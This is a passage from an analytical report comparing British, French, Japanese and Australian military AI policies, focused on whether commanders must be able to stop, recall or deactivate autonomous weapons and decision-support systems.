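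The ministry argues that constant supervision can be "an unnecessary and inappropriate constraint on operational performance". It gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons, which may need defences that fire faster than a person can react. This justifies not making the crew approve each shot, but it doesn't justify denying them a way to turn off automatic fire. The ICRC, by contrast, includes supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate in its minimum requirements.

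A House of Lords committee examined the policy in 2023 and published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December. Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting ‘responsibly’ on military AI* reports that the committee found a gap between the promise to be "ambitious, safe and responsible" and reality. The committee asked for meaningful human control at every stage of an AI weapon's life. The government replied that it was already committed to meaningful human control and was researching which forms work best.

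The exchange left open whether people must be able to stop a system, because the two sides could agree on "meaningful human control" without agreeing that it includes an abort command. The ministry later wrote in JSP 936 that people exercise meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement". It thus explained the more demanding phrase using the more flexible one, which already allowed control through settings made before launch.

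### The instructions in JSP 936

Part 1 of JSP 936 (version 1.1, November 2024) has 209 numbered paragraphs and contains about a dozen instructions that affect whether and how people can stop a system. It does not use the words "override", "disengage" or "deactivate". It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice that staff apply as far as possible.

Several of them depend on the "operational design domain", the conditions in which tests have shown that the AI performs acceptably. A drone trained to recognise vehicles on European farmland, for example, leaves its domain when a unit takes it to a desert.

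| Instruction to staff | Force | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse how functions are divided between people and AI, so that humans remain "in control of" the effects (paragraph 125) | Must | Design |
| Set out where human involvement takes place and who is accountable (58) | Must | For each context of use, and again if it changes |
| Limit the system's behaviour, for example by area, time or function (75) | Must | Design and use |
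| Analyse likely failures and design against them where possible (82) | Must | Design |
| Demonstrate safe behaviour outside the design domain (171) | Must | Testing |
| Consider whether the system should "fail safe" or "fail operational" (209) | Must, where enemy action or other causes may push it outside its domain | Assurance |
| Train users for cases that "trigger reversionary ways of working" (129) | "Essential" | Training |
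| Monitor the AI's surroundings and performance at an appropriate rate (179, 180) | Must | Use |
| Have an expert check output that supports important or risky decisions (180) | Should | Use |
| Halt development or deployment if the ethical risks are unacceptable (91) | Must | Any |
| Take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds (91) | Must | Use |

A system that fails safe goes into a harmless state, while one that fails operational keeps working despite the fault, perhaps with fewer functions. A drone that can no longer determine its position might land, but a missile defence system may have to keep firing. The ministry requires teams to consider this choice carefully but leaves the decision to them.

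"Reversionary ways of working" are the methods people use when the AI is unavailable, and a headquarters needs them to keep working after it switches its software off. *Case Studies*, part of a training tool made with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), describes an AI system that would recommend tactical and strategic decisions and so free up several staff officers' posts. If the army has already moved those officers elsewhere, a commander who distrusts the software can switch it off but has nobody to take over its work. The instruction on training addresses this problem better than a rule that only required an off switch.

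Most of the instructions do not name the person who must carry them out. All ministry staff must apply JSP 936, from a system's first concept to its disposal, and it is meant especially for researchers, project teams, trials units and end users, among others. The ministry explains that its organisations vary too much for it to prescribe roles. Each organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must set up suitable roles with defined responsibilities. Different organisations can therefore give people of different ranks the authority to stop a system.

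### The duty to halt in paragraph 91

Paragraph 91 is the nearest British equivalent to the governable principle. When significant harm is imminent, severe harm is occurring or there is a catastrophic risk, staff must stop deploying or developing the AI system, "in a safe manner", until they have the risks under adequate control. The ministry's example is a system in operation that behaves outside acceptable bounds, "including on ethical grounds". Staff must take it out of use until someone "at the appropriate level" has reviewed it.

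Paragraph 91 has a wider trigger than the American governable principle, which refers to "unintended behavior". A program that proposes targets might work as its designers intended and still keep recommending strikes that endanger many civilians. Paragraph 91 could require staff to stop using it, but the governable principle would not obviously apply. Paragraph 91 also covers decision-support software, which China's criterion and the ICRC's recommendation leave out.

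The words "in a safe manner" cover cases such as a ship that would be in more danger if halting the system left it without its defences. NATO loosened its wording to allow for such cases, but the British text still requires the halt and lets the crew choose a safe time for it.

Paragraph 91 is less clear about a weapon already in flight. "Deployment" most naturally refers to fielding a system, and taking a system "out of use" is a decision about future missions. If a loitering munition attacks a bus, the unit must stop launching others like it, but nothing in the paragraph clearly requires that anyone be able to divert the first one. A lawyer could argue that nobody can halt "imminent" harm without a stop command, so the duty to halt harm implies a duty to provide one. The ICRC makes a similar argument about the duty to cancel an attack. The argument is weaker here because paragraph 91 concerns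 how the ministry manages risk, and grounding the remaining munitions is a plausible way to comply.

The paragraph does not set a time limit either. Staff must monitor a system "at an appropriate rate", which might mean every second for a weapon and every month for a stores program. If they check performance only after each mission, they will learn of a fault too late to stop the attack that revealed it.

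### How compulsory "must" is

In a cover note, the Ministry of Defence calls JSP 936 "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist. Teams that cannot meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply. If an AI system is unable to comply with some requirements, the ministry allows the team to "tailor" them, provided that it assesses and manages the additional risk. Older AI "should", rather than must, meet the requirements as far as possible. A team with a good enough argument can therefore depart from an instruction to demonstrate safe behaviour outside the design domain, even though the instruction is worded as compulsory.

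The approval system provides some protection. Each use of AI needs an ethical risk rating, and those with the highest risk go for approval to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's top officials, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. AI "in kinetic effects", which includes weapons, receives special attention. These officials or ministers could ask how a crew would stop the weapon and refuse approval if the answer was poor.

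However, the rating measures the risk that remains if the safeguards are "in place and working as intended". This gives teams a reason to fit an abort link, because they can count it as a safeguard, but it also lets them assume that the link works. If an enemy is likely to jam the link, the rating may be too low, and the decision may go to a less senior official than it should. The duty to analyse likely failures could correct this if the team's analysis includes jamming.

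In October 2025, the Ministry of Defence published *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the first public account of how the instructions were working. It summarises statements from the Responsible AI Senior Officers. Seventeen organisations had appointed one, from the Army to the company that runs Britain's nuclear warhead programme. The ministry described its implementation of responsible AI as "at a formative stage". Some organisations were not yet using AI, and over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics.

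The Senior Officers make sure that their organisation has suitable procedures, including a route for passing serious risks upwards. They do not test systems or run them in the field, and local teams manage most risks. The report recommends that individual units have officers who report AI incidents, much as safety officers report accidents. This reporting would help with faults that every copy of a program shares. But the report assesses how mature the organisations are, so it is not evidence that anyone has shown that a particular system can be stopped.

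### What the unpublished Part 2 could add

Part 2 of JSP 936 contains a toolkit for assessing ethical risk and is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, another page of the Dstl training tool. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) describe an early version of the toolkit, which starts with a quick first assessment and links each risk to the level of official who must own it. *How do you identify ethical risk?* mentions that the toolkit has a library of example uses and one-page cards on ways of consulting the people affected.

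The toolkit opens with five questions. *The UK's AI Principles* reproduces the fifth, on how the system might fail and with what consequences. Teams must describe who would suffer, how someone might misuse the system and what would happen if it were not used at all. The question does not cover how anyone would stop the system after a failure, though a careful team would probably discuss this, and other parts of the toolkit may cover it directly.

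Since Part 2 of JSP 936 is unpublished, no outsider can show that British guidance omits stop commands. Part 1 contains the directives, and Part 2 contains guidance and best practice to help staff comply with them, so a recommendation in Part 2 to fit an abort link would be advice, not a requirement. It could still matter a great deal, because Part 1 makes an ethical risk assessment compulsory and a project's approval depends on the result.

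The public version of Part 1 also replaces references to other internal policies with a standard phrase. The ministry says this does not materially affect the content. But some of those policies may contain rules on stopping particular kinds of equipment, so the lack of a general rule in JSP 936 does not mean that Britain has no such rules.

### Britain's indirect commitment to governability

Britain has accepted the idea of governability in two international texts. It belongs to NATO, whose principles include governability, and the US State Department listed it among the states that had endorsed the Political Declaration. In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence describes its own principles as "closely aligned with and complementary to" NATO's. In the *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, ministers said they were working with allies on norms and standards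 for military AI.

These commitments do not fill the gap in the national texts, because neither is legally binding and both mention disengagement and deactivation only as examples. JSP 936 also refers to NATO's principles as a whole and never mentions governability, so an engineer could follow it exactly without learning that Britain had agreed to that principle.

### Safety engineering or a missing rule

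Britain may not need a separate rule on stopping military AI. A safety engineer who has to work out how a vehicle could fail, limit where it drives and prove that it behaves safely in unfamiliar conditions will normally fit a stop control as part of that work. The engineer will also have to decide what the vehicle does after it stops, which the one-sentence American principle doesn't address. The Ministry of Defence deliberately prefers this approach. It says compliance depends on how a system does something, and declines to publish a list of acceptable systems.

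Explicitly mentioning the ability to stop a system would not guarantee much either, since even the American principle might allow a weapon that only its own software can switch off.

The argument works well for software, vehicles and aircraft that people continue to supervise, but less well for a munition after launch. Suppose a munition has no radio receiver. Its makers limit it to a small area and twenty minutes, test it thoroughly and program it to crash in an empty field if its sensors fail. An officer sets the limits and approves the launch. On paper, this munition could meet every compulsory instruction in the table, because the policy allows control through settings made in advance.

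Safety analysis may also miss cases like the Grdelica bridge, because it looks for ways the system might fail or leave its design domain. When a train arrives on a bridge that a weapon is correctly attacking, the system has not failed, and it may well have been tested in conditions that included trains. British commanders still have a legal duty to call off the attack, since Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I. JSP 936 requires projects to take legal advice from the start, and a lawyer might insist on an abort link, but states and lawyers dispute whether the duty to cancel implies such a link.

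The missing rule therefore leaves a real gap for weapons that operate beyond supervision, and a minor one elsewhere. The ministry could close it without banning any weapon by requiring each team to record who can stop the system, how, and how quickly, or to explain to the approving official why nobody can. The existing duty to set out where humans are involved comes close to this, but a team can meet it by describing only the decisions made before launch.

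### Pressure on the policy in 2026

The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so the November 2024 version was due for review by November 2026. Version 1.1 still appears to be current. *AI and Defence*, a law firm's commentary by Whittaker, describes a new handbook for AI practitioners that the ministry's Defence AI Centre built around JSP 936. The handbook contains a cycle of testing and monitoring, and templates for recording a system's risks. Its section on law and ethics was still in development.

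The Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), an open letter of 10 June from the defence secretary and other leaders, promised a new strategic approach to AI. One of its actions is to develop the ministry's legal and ethical framework. The letter also announced a task force to speed up the adoption of AI, including swarms of uncrewed systems and tools for places where an enemy disrupts communications. Jamming and large numbers of machines make it hardest for an operator to stop a weapon in time.

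Ministers have kept using the language of 2022. In *Armed Forces* (2026), a written answer from April, defence minister Luke Pollard ruled out autonomous capabilities without context-appropriate human involvement. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports that he again promised legal, safety and control safeguards after Britain joined the CCW consensus on preparing an instrument.

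Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported in June that some officials were considering whether to lift requirements that humans always choose targets. The published policy of 2022 does not contain such a requirement in those words, so the report may refer to internal rules or current practice. Lifting it would make the lack of a rule on stopping more serious, because if nobody chooses the individual target, protection for civilians depends on the limits set before launch and on whether someone can still stop the weapon.

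War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) reports that British politicians have begun to worry about an American "kill switch", meaning that the United States or its companies could cut off AI on which British forces had come to rely. The article calls for guardrails such as mandatory testing, some of which JSP 936 already requires on paper. JSP 936 addresses foreign control only with a recommendation that staff include data, algorithms and models when they assess foreign export restrictions, so that Britain stays free to operate and modify its AI.

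## France's Defence Ethics Committee on partially autonomous weapons

France's Defence Ethics Committee, an advisory body, accepts lethal weapons that find and attack targets by themselves if they stay within a framework that commanders have set, but rejects weapons that can change that framework on their own. Similarly, in British policy, the limits an officer sets before launch can count as human control over a weapon. The French committee recommends several ways of stopping the weapons it accepts but makes emergency deactivation optional.

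The minister of the armed forces inaugurated the Defence Ethics Committee (Comité d'éthique de la défense) on 10 January 2020 and asked it for an opinion on autonomous weapons the same day. The minister appoints its 18 members, who include two retired chiefs of staff, lawyers, academics and engineers. The committee's *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021) sets out six principles and 25 recommendations, none of them binding.

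The opinion covers lethal weapons, including cyber weapons that could kill people, for example by attacking a hospital. It excludes decision-support software and remotely piloted drones.

### Where the line between SALA and SALIA falls

The committee rejects the *système d'armes létal autonome* (SALA), or lethal autonomous weapon system. A SALA can "faire évoluer ses propres règles de fonctionnement" (change its own operating rules), especially its rules for engaging targets, beyond the framework set for its use. It can then compute a decision to act without the command having assessed the situation.

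The committee accepts the *système d'armes létal intégrant de l'autonomie* (SALIA), a lethal weapon system that includes some autonomy. The official English version of the committee's opinion, *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021), calls these systems "partially autonomous". A commander assesses the situation and then assigns tasks to the SALIA within limits of time and space. The tasks can include identifying and attacking a target.

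A munition that searches a valley for tanks and attacks any it finds can therefore be a SALIA if it cannot enlarge its search area or add lorries to its list of targets. Most other texts would call it autonomous. An appendix to the opinion acknowledges that the ICRC classes some systems as autonomous that French doctrine calls semi-autonomous. The ICRC's request that people be able to deactivate autonomous weapons therefore applies to many SALIA.

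A SALIA is harder to distinguish from a SALA when the weapon can learn. The committee accepts that a SALIA may carry machine-learning software that can change its assigned rules during a mission. It differs from a SALA because the chain of command must keep control over such changes. The committee wants the armed forces to define when learning during a mission is allowed, and notes that, according to engineering guidelines, learning should preferably take place after the mission.

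The committee also recognises that commanders might be tempted to let a weapon operate outside its permitted framework, since doing so could "exceptionnellement" (exceptionally) bring a military advantage. For example, a drone might be following an enemy column that is about to leave the drone's permitted area. The committee therefore argues that the distinction cannot depend only on people using the weapon properly, and that technical or organisational safeguards must also prevent the weapon from leaving its framework.

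Neither of the committee's definitions depends on whether a person can stop the weapon. The appendix quotes one that does, from the armed forces' joint doctrine centre (CICDE), in which a fully autonomous system has no link of subordination to the chain of command, "et donc de contrôle et désactivation" (and therefore none of control and deactivation). This resembles China's "impossibility for termination", but the committee left it out of its own definition of a SALA. A press report reposted by SDQuébec (2021) described SALIA as weapons that let humans take back control as a last resort, but the committee's definition does not require this.

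### The recommendations on stopping

The passages on stopping are scattered through the recommendations and the reasoning behind them. The translations in this table are literal.

| Subject | Words of the opinion | What the committee asks |
|---|---|---|
| Changing or cancelling a mission (recommendation 5) | "annuler la mission" (cancel the mission) | Only the chain of command may do it |
| Leaving the framework (6 and 7) | "capacités de dérogation à ce cadre" (capacity to depart from this framework) | A SALIA must not have this capacity without the chain of command, which must approve any new framework, however urgent the situation |
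| Passing on a mission (8) | "sans validation par la chaîne de commandement" (without approval by the chain of command) | One SALIA must not be able to give another a mission that exceeds the original framework |
| Emergency deactivation (17) | "si c'est opportun, des mécanismes de désactivation d'urgence" (if appropriate, emergency deactivation mechanisms) | Mechanisms must guarantee human control, and these may be among them |
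| Interruption (paragraph 133) | "rappel à la base, interruption" (recall to base, interruption) | An option for giving people the means to intervene |
| Lost link (paragraph 133) | "autodestruction en cas de perte de liaison" (self-destruction if the link is lost) | An option, which designers should adapt to the weapon's speed and surroundings |

The means of intervention in paragraph 133 "may" also include permanent communication, tracking the weapon's position and confirming orders by two different means. The committee gives "importance majeure" (major importance) to a device that deactivates the system after an incident, but considers it only one solution among several.

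The official English version of recommendation 17 has "if necessary" where the French has "si c'est opportun" ("if advisable"). The English sounds stricter. A ministry might accept that a deactivation device is necessary for safety and still think it inadvisable, for example because an enemy could learn to trigger it.

The committee uses "neutralising" only for enemy weapons and targets. It wants France to be able to neutralise hostile SALA and SALIA, but does not recommend self-neutralization in the sense of the 1996 mines protocol.

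Recommendation 5 specifies who has the authority to cancel a mission, but not whether the order can reach the weapon. It also leaves unclear whether an operator who sees a bus on the screen must wait for a superior to stop the attack. The committee says elsewhere that soldiers must have the information to follow a mission and intervene if necessary. The two passages are consistent if an operator may break off one attack but only the command may cancel the whole mission. This reading also agrees with Quéguiner's view of the duty to suspend an attack.

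The committee doubts that people will always manage to intervene. Besides the automation bias that the ICRC describes, operators may lose confidence in their ability to take over, or misread the machine's behaviour because they have too much or too little information. The committee concludes that humans cannot be treated as the last resort for taking back control "dans n'importe quelle situation" (in just any situation). The German anti-militarist group Informationsstelle Militarisierung made a similar point against the French approach in *Frankreich* (2021), arguing that the speed and the amount of material would prevent a person from making a competent final decision. The committee responds to the problem by relying more on training and on limits that the command sets in advance, so it matters more that those limits are right.

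The committee suggests two questions for the legal review of a new weapon: up to what point must the chain of command be able to cancel the weapon's action, and how should the weapon behave if it loses communication? The committee does not prescribe the answers, but to answer the first question properly, a project team would have to identify the last moment at which an abort still works.

### A drone that loses contact

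Suppose a commander sends a partially autonomous drone to spend 40 minutes finding and attacking armoured vehicles in a valley. After 15 minutes, the enemy jams its radio link. Five minutes later, headquarters learns that refugees are entering the valley on tractors and wants to call the drone back.

Recommendation 5 gives the chain of command the authority to cancel the mission, but a drone that has lost its communications link cannot receive the order. Its behaviour then depends on what its designers and commander decided beforehand. Under the CICDE's definition of a semi-autonomous system, in the appendix, a system that unintentionally loses its link must strictly respect "le dernier cadre de mission reçu" (the last mission framework received). The framework may include instructions to return, or to wait for the link once the mission is complete.

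If the commander had told the drone to return whenever it lost the link, it would already be flying back. Otherwise, it could keep searching for another 20 minutes and attack a tractor that it mistook for an armoured vehicle. It would still be a partially autonomous weapon (SALIA), because it had not changed its rules or left its area. It would be closer to a fully autonomous weapon (SALA) if its software, finding no tanks, added other vehicles to the target list without approval.

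The appendix makes the permissive reading more likely, although it only restates the CICDE's definitions without turning them into recommendations. A stricter reader could object that the drone no longer qualifies as a SALIA once it has lost contact, because the definition requires safeguards against the command giving up its assessment of the situation, and headquarters can no longer act on what it knows. However, the definition places that assessment before the commander assigns the task, and the CICDE allows a crew to cut the link on purpose, for example to keep the weapon hidden.

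A self-destruct device that worked as soon as the link failed would have protected the refugees from a mistaken attack, though not necessarily from falling wreckage. The risk from wreckage is presumably why the committee wants designers to adapt such devices to the weapon's speed and surroundings. A jammer could also trigger the device, and the army would lose an aircraft each time. Returning to base is usually better for a reusable drone because only the mission is lost. A munition that cannot land has to crash, disarm itself or carry on.

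If the link came back after 30 minutes, headquarters could cancel the mission with ten minutes left. But the committee suggests confirming orders by two different means, and if headquarters had adopted this and one of them was still jammed, the drone might reject the cancellation. Double confirmation makes sense for an order to attack, because an enemy might forge one. A false order to stop usually does much less harm than a delayed one, but the committee does not distinguish between orders to attack and orders to stop.

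The opinion therefore allows a drone that nobody can recall for part of its mission, or for all of it if the command chose radio silence. This is hard to reconcile with one of the committee's main arguments against SALA. The committee says that the French constitution requires the political authorities to have the armed forces freely at their disposal, and that a SALA would break the chain of command. A SALIA that is out of contact formally remains under that chain of command, but nobody in the chain can intervene for 15 minutes.

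### What the ministry adopted

France had renounced the use of fully autonomous weapons before the committee met. In a speech on 5 April 2019, the minister promised that "Terminator" would not march in the 14 July parade. The committee wanted the refusal to cover manufacture and export too. According to ActuIA's *Intégration de l'autonomie des systèmes d'armes létaux*, a trade press report, the ministry responded by condemning any wish to develop, use or export weapons that can change their rules for using lethal force beyond the original framework, which is almost the committee's own definition of fully autonomous weapons. The minister was to comment on the rest of the opinion once her departments had studied it.

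Within five months, France cited the opinion as a basis for its policy in *Possible consensus recommendations* (2021), a paper to the CCW's expert group dated 27 September. France proposed that states commit not to develop, acquire or use fully autonomous lethal weapons, and that they regulate partially autonomous ones. The rules for the latter include legal reviews, training, and technical safeguards against failure and misuse. They do not mention deactivation and so omit recommendation 17, though the paper otherwise follows the committee closely.

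The *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021), which France submitted with Germany on the same day, does mention deactivation twice, in a list of measures that states could agree to carry out nationally. One measure is the "ability to de-activate the system if and when necessary, unless technically not feasible", alongside communication links. Under another, if the weapon overrides the framework of its mission without human approval, the operator should be able to deactivate it, or it should deactivate or destroy itself, unless this is technically not feasible.

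These proposals are stronger than recommendation 17 because they make deactivation the rule and require a technical reason for omitting it. The exception also looks deliberately narrow. The same paper exempts reviews after an operation where they are "technically or operationally not feasible", but its exception for deactivation omits "operationally". A government could not easily use inconvenience as a reason to omit an abort link, but it could still cite jamming, as with the ICRC's "feasible".

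The second measure is an emergency stop for a SALIA that starts to behave like a SALA. It would not help the refugees in the valley, because the drone hunting there never left its framework. Only the general ability to deactivate the drone would help them, and the jammer has removed that ability.

France has kept the two tiers since then. They also appear in the European proposal that Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022) made to the CCW talks. In a paper for the CCW's annual meeting, France (2024) again proposed banning weapons that act "without any form of human subordination" and argued that other weapons did not need to be banned. A SALIA without an abort command therefore belongs in the regulated tier, and whether it is acceptable depends on how strict the regulation is. France did not block the elements that the expert group adopted by consensus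 in September 2026, which probably include deactivation.

Two French members of parliament, Chatelain and Bayou (2023), proposed adding a supervision requirement to the military programming law for 2024 to 2030. *Amendement No DN549* would have required new drones to have a level of autonomy at which "une tutelle humaine est toujours présente" (human oversight is always present). It did not specify that the person overseeing a drone could stop it. Chatelain and Bayou withdrew the amendment.

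The ministry's AI strategy has also been concerned with sovereign control of the technology, meaning that France does not depend on others for it. A report by a task force on AI in support of defence followed the minister's 2019 speech, and on 1 May 2024 the ministry created AMIAD, an agency for defence AI, to secure this control. Sovereign control helps with stopping a weapon, because engineers can hardly certify a shutdown function in software they cannot inspect, but it does not give a commander the means to recall a drone.

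The committee has since issued opinions on matters it left out in 2021. One deals with soldiers' digital equipment. Another, the Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies* (2025), covers military AI in general and contains nine principles and 12 recommendations. None of these texts shows that the ministry has ordered French engineers to fit a deactivation device.

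### Whether anyone would build a SALA

France may lose nothing by renouncing SALA. The committee writes that the French definitions of full autonomy describe an extreme degree of autonomy, in systems that "n'existent pas à ce jour" (do not exist at present). A 2020 report of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, found that a fully autonomous lethal weapon was of no operational interest to the armed forces, because every weapon has to fit into a chain of command.

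In 2018, AI for Humanity, the report of a government-commissioned mission led by the mathematician and politician Cédric Villani, had already warned of this problem. It advised against a definition so broad that it threatened existing weapons, but also against one so narrow that it "would not cover any of the relevant systems". The 2020 parliamentary report used a wider definition than the committee's. It covered weapons that can choose and engage a target alone in a changing environment, which would include many SALIA.

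The committee kept the class narrow for several reasons. It wanted to avoid alarming language that treats machines as if they set their own rules as humans do, so it took its idea of autonomy from robotics. Like the British ministry, it also wanted partially autonomous defences against hypersonic missiles, as well as against swarms of small drones. A wide definition might have led to a ban on these defences too, and one of the committee's six principles is that no future refusal of SALA should extend to SALIA. In War on the Rocks, a committee member argued that LAWS should mean only fully autonomous weapons, and that partially autonomous ones could be ethically acceptable under certain conditions.

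The committee considered SALA feasible in the medium term and thought that a hostile state or a terrorist group might use them against France. A group that cares little about whom it kills has less need for a chain of command. The committee also feared that software that keeps learning in service could gradually turn a partially autonomous weapon into a SALA.

This is a fair defence of the ban, as it was of China's, but it doesn't justify relying on the ban. The SALA class also excludes most of the autonomous weapons that armies are likely to want, so their safety depends on the conditions for SALIA. Those conditions strictly limit who may change a mission but are much less strict about ensuring that someone can stop it. The committee could have kept its narrow definition and still required an emergency stop for every SALIA, except where the designers could show that none would work.

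## Japanese and Australian guidance

France's ethics committee offered emergency deactivation as an option for partially autonomous weapons, but Japan's guideline for developing military AI mentions disengaging or deactivating a system only in a quotation from the Political Declaration. Japan relies on reviews that a project must pass before the equipment enters service. Australia has described control over autonomous weapons as a series of layers from design to use. Its 2021 method for ethical AI in defence is a technical report, not policy.

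### Japan's policy of July 2024

Japan's defence ministry set out its approach to AI in *防衛省ＡＩ活用推進基本方針* (2024), which official translations call either the Basic Policy or the AI Strategy. The ministry wants to use AI mainly in seven fields: finding and identifying targets, intelligence, command and control, logistics, uncrewed vehicles, cyber security and office work. It wants this partly because Japan's population is shrinking and the armed forces have to manage with fewer people. This makes AI harder to stop, since a force that adopts it to save labour will also have fewer people to watch it.

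Under the ministry's policy, AI supports human judgement, and those who use it need to keep humans involved. The policy does not define involvement or mention switching a system off.

The AI Guidelines for Business, which two civilian ministries issued in April 2024, give more specific advice. The defence ministry reproduces the points it considers important for its own work. Humans should be able to control a system, with monitoring and countermeasures where necessary. Organisations should plan how to respond to events that make a system unsafe, and be ready to act quickly. Developers should look for ways to limit risks such as losing control of a robot connected to the AI.

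An off switch would be an obvious way to follow this advice, but the civilian guidelines are voluntary. The defence ministry treats them as one reference among others because parts of them do not suit defence. The ministry promised to write a guideline on research and development for its own forces and to keep studying how to ensure "responsible use" from research to operation. It published the guideline eleven months later.

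### How the 2025 guideline sorts projects

The Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025) covers projects from the first concept to the end of development, mainly those that build prototypes. The people who plan and run these projects "should comply with" it. The ministry calls it a living document and expects to update it. Defence minister Nakatani announced the guideline at a press conference on 6 June 2025.

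The guideline applies only to machine learning, so it apparently does not cover a munition that recognises enemy radars by fixed rules, such as a list of signal frequencies. An operator may need to call off such a munition just as urgently as one that uses machine learning.

The ministry sorts projects in three steps:

1. The project team asks whether the AI's output affects any function with destructive capability. If it does not, the equipment is low-risk, and the project office assesses the risks itself.
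2. If it does, a panel that includes legal experts reviews the concept before the project starts. The ministry cancels a project that fails.
3. A project that passes is high-risk and goes to a technical review. Specialists within the ministry repeat this review at several points, such as before they approve the design, before testing and before operation begins.

An uncrewed vehicle that only carries supplies would normally be low-risk, while a drone that picks its own targets would be high-risk.

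Targeting software is harder to classify. A program that chooses which incoming missile a ship's gun will fire at clearly affects a destructive function. A separate program that shows a commander a ranked list of targets may not, because the guideline covers destructive functions within the system that contains the equipment, and a person decides whether to act on the list. A project office could therefore classify this program as low-risk and check its own work, even though a commander who trusts the list too much can still approve a mistaken strike.

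The Japan Times raised a similar concern about the high-risk reviews, pointing out that ministry officials do the screening themselves. The technical reviewers consult outside experts only when they think it necessary. The newspaper added that the reviews depend on how much companies reveal about data they regard as their intellectual property.

The ministry decides case by case how far to apply the guideline to projects already under way, so parts of the process may not apply to the first projects. Its summary slides, *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025), show four examples of its work on AI: an uncrewed surface vessel for combat support, a long-endurance underwater vehicle, a ground vehicle system and AI for drones. According to the dates on the slides, three of the four began before the guideline existed, and the underwater vehicle project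 was due to finish in the 2024 fiscal year.

### The requirements

Reviewers check each high-risk project against two legal and policy requirements (A) and seven technical requirements (B). Low-risk projects are self-assessed against only the technical requirements.

| Requirement | What reviewers check | How it could involve stopping |
|---|---|---|
| A-1, lawful use | The concept allows attackers to distinguish civilians, avoid excessive harm and take precautions | Precautions run from choosing a target to carrying out the attack |
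| A-2, human involvement | The weapon is not a lethal one that operates completely without human involvement | The requirement calls for human judgement and a responsible chain of command |
| B-1, human responsibility | Operators can be involved and exercise control at the right time and to the right degree | Control could include an abort command |
| B-2, operators' understanding | Operators can learn the system's behaviour, avoid over-reliance and improve it after a malfunction | Operators have to notice the malfunction first |
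| B-3, fairness | Bias stays within an acceptable level | Only indirectly |
| B-4, verifiability and transparency | Others can check the data, methods and algorithms later | Records help to explain a fault |
| B-5, reliability and validity | The team uses varied tests and data that resemble real operations | Tests could include a stop command |
| B-6, safety | A safety mechanism reduces the risk of malfunction or serious failure | The mechanism could shut the system down |
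| B-7, compliance with law | Measures prevent unlawful operation | They could include a way to cancel an attack |

The final column shows what a careful reviewer might ask. None of the requirements tells an engineer to fit a stop command.

A-1 offers the best legal argument for requiring that a weapon can be stopped after launch. Reviewers have to ask whether the concept allows precautions against harm to civilians up to the execution of an attack. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, to which both Japan and Australia are parties, includes the duty to cancel or suspend an attack among those precautions. A reviewer could reasonably ask how anyone would cancel an attack by a weapon that cannot receive orders. The ministry could reply, as critics of the ICRC's position do, that careful limits before launch are enough.

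### Malfunction and stopping in the Japanese text

B-1 is the most demanding of the technical requirements for a weapon in flight. For example, a munition that searches for tanks for thirty minutes, has no radio receiver and destroys itself at the end could pass A-2, because a commander decides on the launch and chooses the area. Its self-destruct charge might count as a safety mechanism under B-6. But B-1 requires a design that lets operators exercise appropriate control when they use the system, so the company proposing the munition would have to argue that setting the limits in advance is enough control. The reviewers decide what is "appropriate", so they could accept or reject that argument.

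B-2 requires a design that lets an operator who notices a malfunction during monitoring "improve" the system (改善 in the Japanese original, *装備品等の研究開発における責任あるＡＩ適用ガイドライン*). Retraining the software or reporting the fault to its makers would fit this description, but both are too slow to stop a munition that is about to hit a bus carrying passengers.

The appendix suggests tools for meeting the requirements, taken from a US Department of Defense toolkit. For B-2, it recommends software that detects "drift", meaning that the data the AI receives in service no longer resembles the data it learned from. Heavy snow, for example, could cause drift for a drone trained on summer images. For B-6, it suggests a library of programs that pick out abnormal values. These tools help people notice unintended behaviour, which the American governable principle also requires, but a person or another part of the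 system still has to act on the warning.

The Political Declaration's wording on disengaging or deactivating systems appears in a table of measures that endorsing states should take. The ministry says its guideline puts Japan's international commitments into concrete form, so a reviewer could use the table to interpret B-6. But the ministry did not make this measure a requirement.

The Japanese translation is also slightly narrower than the English text of the Declaration. It translates "disengaging" as stopping the system's 交戦, or combat engagement. Software that ranks targets does not engage anybody, so only the second option, stopping its operation, would apply to it. In English, an officer could also "disengage" such software from a task while leaving it switched on. The difference matters because Japanese engineers are likely to work from the translation.

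### Japan's 2024 paper on autonomous weapons

The ministry based its requirements on a paper that Japan had sent to the United Nations on 24 May 2024. That paper, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working paper submitted by Japan to the United Nations on emerging technologies* (2024), is more explicit about stopping than the guideline that followed it. Japan wants to limit the targets, duration, area and scale of a lawful autonomous weapon's operations "through self-destruction, self-deactivation and self-neutralization mechanisms, etc." However, built-in mechanisms do little to control which targets a weapon chooses. Japan and Australia had both joined the 2022 allied proposal at the CCW that listed such mechanisms. For detailed measures, the Japanese paper refers to draft articles that the two states sponsored with others in 2023.

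The paper also gives a reason for a human stop command when it argues that human involvement is important for having the means "to prevent or correct errors, malfunctions, and out-of-control behavior". Correcting a weapon that is already out of control requires a person, or at least a mechanism acting for them, to intervene while it operates. Japan also lists loss of control among the causes of unintended attacks, which it says no responsible military wants. It calls for safeguards against such attacks but does not specify who would have to use the safeguards.

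The 2025 guideline reflects only part of Japan's paper to the United Nations. The paper would prohibit weapons that nobody can use lawfully and lethal weapons that operate completely without human involvement. These prohibitions correspond closely to the guideline's requirements A-1 and A-2. The requirements do not include the phrase about out-of-control behaviour or the self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms, which Japan had told the United Nations were particularly important.

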